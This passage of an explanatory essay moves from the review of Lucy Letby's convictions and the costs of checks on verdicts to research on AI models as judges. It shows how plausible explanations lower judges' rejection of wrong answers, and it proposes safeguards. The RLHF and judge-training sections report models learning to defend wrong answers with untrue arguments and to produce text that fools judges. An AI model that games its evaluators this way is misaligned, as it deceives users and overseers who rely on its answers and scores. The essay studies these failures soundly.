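As in de Berk's case, much depends on how independent the pieces of evidence are. The judge told jurors that if they were sure Letby had deliberately harmed one baby, they could take that into account when considering the charges involving the others. So if the insulin evidence fails, the remaining charges lose support too. The CCRC needs to establish whether the experts identified suspicious events without knowing who was on duty, and whether they applied the same standard when Letby was absent.

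In July 2026 the CCRC directed the Metropolitan Police to investigate one aspect of the original case, and a formal investigation began in August. Officers are reportedly examining an email from an important prosecution witness that differs from his evidence (Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*). In November Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review, citing reported clinical safety concerns involving the prosecution expert Peter Hindmarsh and alleged disclosure failures (IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026)). Those allegations do not establish that his evidence was wrong.

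A public inquiry reported in September that the hospital could have prevented some of the killings, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. The inquiry assumed Letby was guilty, so its findings do not independently confirm the verdicts. In early December 2026 the convictions still stood, and the CCRC had not decided whether to refer them.

### What the checks cost

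A check that excludes false evidence will also exclude some true evidence. Suppose 950 of 1,000 confessions are true and 50 are false. A reliability hearing that excludes half of the false confessions and 2% of the true ones would remove 25 false ones and 19 true ones. If it excluded 10% of the true confessions, it would remove 95 true ones. Some of those guilty suspects would still be convicted on other evidence, but others would go free. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Checks that add information, such as opening the file or testing a stored swab, avoid most of this problem because they can also confirm guilt. The DNA tests that North Carolina's commission arranged supported the conviction in 16 cases.

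Reopening cases also hurts victims and bereaved families, who may have to hear the evidence again and then learn that nobody knows who did it. They and the public need verdicts to be final at some point. The Law Commission therefore wants trials to remain the main way of establishing facts. It is reasonable to reject an application that only repeats the arguments made at trial. The case for finality is much weaker when the state holds untested or undisclosed evidence, and a wrong verdict gives a family no real answer about the crime.

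Money is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Since 2010, North Carolina's commission has received just over $4 million in federal grants for DNA cases, and investigations under those grants have helped clear 12 people. That is about $340,000 per person, not counting the commission's state budget. The state pays exonerated people $50,000 for each year in prison, up to $750,000, so finding an error several years sooner can offset much of the cost.

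Compensation rules can also discourage people from proving their innocence. In England and Wales, a person whose conviction is quashed must prove innocence beyond reasonable doubt to be paid. The Law Commission has proposed lowering the standard to more likely than not. Kassin and colleagues want American states to stop denying payment to innocent people for having confessed or pleaded guilty, since police may have pressured them into it.

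## Judging explanations given by AI systems

Courts rarely learn which of their verdicts were wrong, so it is hard to measure in court how much a plausible explanation makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. Researchers who study AI systems can measure this because they can set questions whose answers they already know.

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. They often give reasons with their answers, and a judge has to accept or reject each answer, usually without an answer key. The judge may be a person or, because people are slow and expensive, another model. Developers use the verdicts to measure how good a model is and to train it, by rewarding the answers the judge accepts. If the judge accepts wrong answers, the model learns to produce more of them.

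### The same answers with and without explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. The answers came from a separate run of GPT-5.4 mini, which answered 180 questions, 84 of them correctly. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, and rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The researchers counted the first two ratings as rejections.

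They then repeated the test, adding explanations to the same answers. Some were plain justifications that a model wrote after the answer was fixed. Some were reasoning traces, which are the steps a model writes on the way to an answer, and others were arguments designed to persuade. As controls, the researchers used reasoning about a different question and generic remarks that would fit any image.

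| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic remarks | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Judges rejected wrong answers less often when the answers came with explanations, by 12.7 percentage points for plain justifications and 13.8 for reasoning traces. Cai and colleagues use the term "plausibility capture" for cases where a plausible explanation makes a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. Deliberate attempts to persuade did not increase the effect on average. Even after calling an answer definitely incorrect, judges accepted it 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% for generic remarks.

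In the controls, extra text alone did not produce the effect. Generic remarks made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and reasoning about another question made them much more likely to do so. The explanation apparently has to support the particular answer.

Some judges could not have answered the questions themselves, but this does not fully explain the result. The researchers also built a set of 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges got 93% of these questions right when answering directly, but persuasive explanations still reduced how often they rejected the wrong answers, from 84% to about 77%.

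### A lower bar for acceptance

The explanations also made judges less likely to reject correct answers. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or simply more willing to accept answers. The theory describes a judge with two numbers. Discriminability (*d′*) measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion (*c*) measures how strict the judge is about accepting answers.

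Both come from the two rejection rates. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then:

*d′* = *z*(wrong answers rejected) − *z*(correct answers rejected)

*c* = ½ × [*z*(wrong answers rejected) + *z*(correct answers rejected)]

Gemma 3-12B, a small model from Google, rejected 46.9% of wrong answers and 28.6% of correct ones when given no explanation. With plain justifications, it rejected 21.9% of wrong answers and 10.7% of correct ones. Its ability to tell the two apart hardly changed (*d′* went from 0.49 to 0.47), but it accepted both much more readily (*c* fell from −0.32 to −1.01).

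Across the 14 judges, the criterion fell by an average of 0.39 with plain justifications and 0.45 with reasoning traces. Average discriminability rose by less than 0.1, but the confidence intervals included zero, so the true change could be a modest improvement or a modest decline.

A lower bar would be reasonable if correct answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with an explanation. In this experiment every answer had one, so the presence of an explanation had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no information about whether the answer was correct. Only the explanation's content could help, and most judges did not clearly use it.

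Overall accuracy barely reflects the problem. It fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the extra correct answers that judges accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. Based on the average rejection rates, a developer who used these judges to score GPT-5.4 mini would have put it at about 67% without explanations and 78% with plain justifications, when its true score was 47%.

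### Two models that resisted, and the attempted remedies

The effect was largest in the eight open models, which rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often on average. Four of the six commercial models rejected them 4 to 13 points less often, and the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected them more often.

These two models resisted in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter whenever text came with the answer, by about the same amount whether the text was a justification or generic remarks. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with *d′* rising by 0.50 under plain justifications. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, however, Luna's rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8%.

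Cai and colleagues ran all the commercial judges at the lowest reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one. But having the judges reason first did not remove the effect in six open models.

The researchers also tried adding one sentence to the instructions of ten judges. Before this change, the judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers given without an explanation and 24.4% of those given with a persuasive one. Telling them to be conservative raised the rejection rate for answers with persuasive explanations to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might bias them had almost no effect.

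The conservative instruction worked best on Gemma 3-12B, whose rejection of wrong answers rose from 25.8% to 48.5%. But its rejection of correct answers also rose, from 9.8% to 24.8%, and its ability to tell the two apart (*d′*) stayed at 0.64. The instruction had only raised the model's threshold for accepting answers back up. The New Jersey jury instructions had a similar effect on mock jurors, who became more sceptical of both strong and weak identifications.

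### Long chains of reasoning

Showing judges the full chain of reasoning behind an answer can lead them to accept more wrong answers, although it might also help them find the step that went wrong. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested ten text-only judges on factual and mathematical questions. In one set of 500 factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. When the same model judged all 500 answers, it accepted 57.8% without the reasoning and 88.0% with it.

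A chain of reasoning that contains an early mistake can still be persuasive, because every later step is consistent with the mistake. When asked about the girl in the music video for a Green Day song, Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album and then reasoned its way to a wrong name. Weak judges accepted the answer after reading this reasoning.

Tu and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are more selective and can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors. On the same 500 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the answer key 75.8% of the time without the reasoning and 84.0% with it. However, the underlying figures imply that the share of correct answers it rejected rose from about 9% to 44%. Its *d′* fell from roughly 1.9 to 1.6, which could be due to chance. Its accuracy rose mainly because it became stricter and most of the answers were wrong. The two other strong judges, GPT-4o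 and DeepSeek-V3.1, also became stricter on this set without any gain in *d′*.

The opposite illusion appeared on easy arithmetic problems, where 94% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B's agreement with the answer key rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when given the reasoning, but it then accepted 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have scored 94%.

Even strong judges accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model. Judges responded to the smoothness of the reasoning as well as its accuracy. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, nearly all judges accepted fewer answers, although the answers were the same. The judges could not write out their own reasoning before deciding, which may have made them easier to mislead.

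### Judges that explain their own verdicts

An AI model acting as a judge can also give reasons for its verdict, as Dutch and German judges must, and these reasons may be rationalisations. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small models to compare two summaries of a document. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries with the same meaning, so neither was better. The researchers then labelled one summary as a language model's work and the other as an older program's.

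In one test, the judges first received the wrong labels and then the right ones. With ordinary instructions, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries stayed the same. They also rewrote their explanations heavily when the labels changed but the verdict did not. For two of the five models, a substantial share of the new explanations matched what the labels suggested.

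Tapwal and colleagues reduced the problem by making the judge work in stages. It first wrote notes on each summary, quoting the passages that supported them. It could not change the notes afterwards and had to score the summaries from them alone. With this procedure, the judges changed their verdicts only 5% to 22% of the time after seeing the correct labels. The procedure resembles the rule that fingerprint examiners should record the features of a crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's.

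The evidence is weaker than these differences suggest, because the study covered only summaries and small models and reported no confidence intervals. Wrong labels also did not consistently move verdicts in the expected direction, so the judges were not simply favouring whichever summary had the better label.

### People as judges

People have a similar difficulty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants questions that a model had answered, along with its explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Many of the questions required specialist knowledge, so participants had to rely largely on the explanations.

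The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Participants generally overestimated how often the model was right, and their estimates separated correct answers from wrong ones less well than the model's confidence did. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

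Matching the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence helped with both problems, unlike the warnings given to model judges. When low confidence was expressed as doubt, participants' estimates became more realistic and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's internal confidence is a good guide to whether its answers are right. The experiment also used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, and participants had no reason to investigate an answer as a doctor or lawyer might.

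### Training a model to win approval

To train a model on people's judgments, developers most commonly collect people's ratings of its answers, use the ratings to build an automatic scoring system, and then adjust the model to score highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers more correct or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. People then had three minutes to assess each answer and ten to assess each program.

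Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On programming, the share of mistaken human assessments rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one scoring system and from 46.7% to 70.2% under the other. Although nobody designed the scoring systems to reward misleading answers, the trained models learned, among other things, to defend wrong answers with consistent but untrue arguments.

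The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even then, and the evaluators had little time. The study is therefore early evidence that training on approval can go wrong, but it cannot show how large the effect is in current models.

Replacing the people with better AI judges does not necessarily solve this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treated one strong model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The study then trained other models to get high scores from these judges.

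Models trained against the immediate judges eventually scored highly with those judges but worse and worse with the strong one. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with both, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that these models had learned to produce text that fooled the judges. One small model reached about 90% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, ahead of several leading models, even though the judge there was a different model, GPT-4.1.

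In that experiment, the researchers had trained the reasoning judges on the strong judge's written reasoning, so the strong judge's agreement with their scores was not independent confirmation. The result largely disappeared when the researchers trained the reasoning judges without it. Shared training may therefore have given the judges the same weaknesses.

### Coherence as a training signal

Developers can also train a model without any judge, by rewarding answers that fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced one such method, internal coherence maximisation. It starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from text but has not been trained on the task. An algorithm looks for a set of labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", that are logically consistent. For example, two different totals for the same sum cannot both be correct. The labels must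 also be mutually predictable, meaning the model can predict each one well from the others. The developers then train on these labels as if people had supplied them.

The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it performed about as well as an assistant trained on commercial-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. This is strong evidence that coherence can bring out knowledge a model already has.

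*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this works. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to its whole set of answers, and proves that training for coherence succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the real data. C. I. Lewis similarly held that agreement among witnesses supports a claim only if each witness is somewhat credible to begin with. If the pretrained model has a consistent misconception, the most coherent set of answers may include it.

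For the same reason, repeated answers from one model are not independent evidence. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and a developer asks each question five times. If its errors were independent, five matching answers would be right 99.9% of the time. But suppose the model always gets 10% of the questions wrong because of a fixed misconception, and makes independent errors on the rest, with the same overall accuracy of 80%. Five matching answers would then be right only 83% of the time, compared with 80% for a single answer. Accuracy estimates based on agreement between judge and jury have the same weakness.

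Cai and colleagues' study found some signs of such shared errors, although it was not designed to test for them. Without explanations, GPT-5.4 mini rejected 17.7% of its own wrong answers and 28.0% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 31.2% of its own and 40.6% of those by GPT-5.4 mini. Each model was about ten percentage points less likely to reject its own wrong answers than the other's. The two sets contained only 96 and 50 wrong answers, so chance could account for some of this difference.

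### Court safeguards for AI answers

The most direct lesson from forensic science is to have the judge reach a verdict before it sees the explanation. Telling a model to form its own view first is weaker, because it can already see the explanation. In the test with ten judges, that instruction recovered only about 3 of the 16 points lost, whereas withholding the explanation would have avoided the loss altogether. A developer could record the judge's verdict on the answer alone, then show it the explanation and require a specific reason for any change. Judges like GPT-5.6 Luna, which used explanations well, would still benefit from them, and unjustified changes would be easier to spot.

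Another safeguard is to trace each fact to its source, as one would with a detail in a confession. If an explanation of a chart mentions a falling line, the judge should find that line in the chart before crediting the explanation. The staged procedure that Tapwal and colleagues tested similarly requires quotations. Developers should also check whether the judge learned from the model it is judging, or from another judge whose opinion they plan to use as confirmation.

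In adversarial debate, two models defend opposing answers before a judge. Both answers then come with a plausible case, so having an explanation no longer favours either. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* lists debate among the methods that have performed as well as training on correct answers. It also analyses debate as a way of increasing coherence, so here too the models must already be close to the truth. Two copies of one model may share a misconception, and then neither will argue for the right answer. The Rupp trial had the same problem, because neither side knew about the car in the river.

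### Where the comparison with courts fails

A developer can run a model judge on the same answer many times, with and without the explanation, whereas a juror who hears a case again will remember it. This allowed Cai and colleagues to isolate the effect of an explanation on a single verdict. Developers can also measure a judge's error rate on thousands of questions with known answers, which is the kind of test PCAST wanted for forensic examiners. Such tests should report separately how often the judge rejects right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones, since both rates can change greatly with little effect on overall accuracy.

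Developers can also choose how strict an AI judge should be. Criminal courts make conviction difficult because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. An AI judge that screens medical advice might need to be strict, while one that suggests ideas for a person to check could accept more mistakes.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, judge models that agreed closely with the strong model on a fixed test still failed when other models were trained against them. Lawyers also try to persuade jurors, but they do not get thousands of attempts to find out what works on the same jury. A developer who uses a judge model for training therefore needs to keep testing it on the answers that training produces, using a separate check that is not used in training.

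Tests with known answers also leave out questions that people cannot answer themselves, where AI judges would be most useful. A judge's error rate may be higher on these questions than on the easier ones tested, because the judge is more likely to share the answering model's mistakes and less able to spot a flaw in the explanation.
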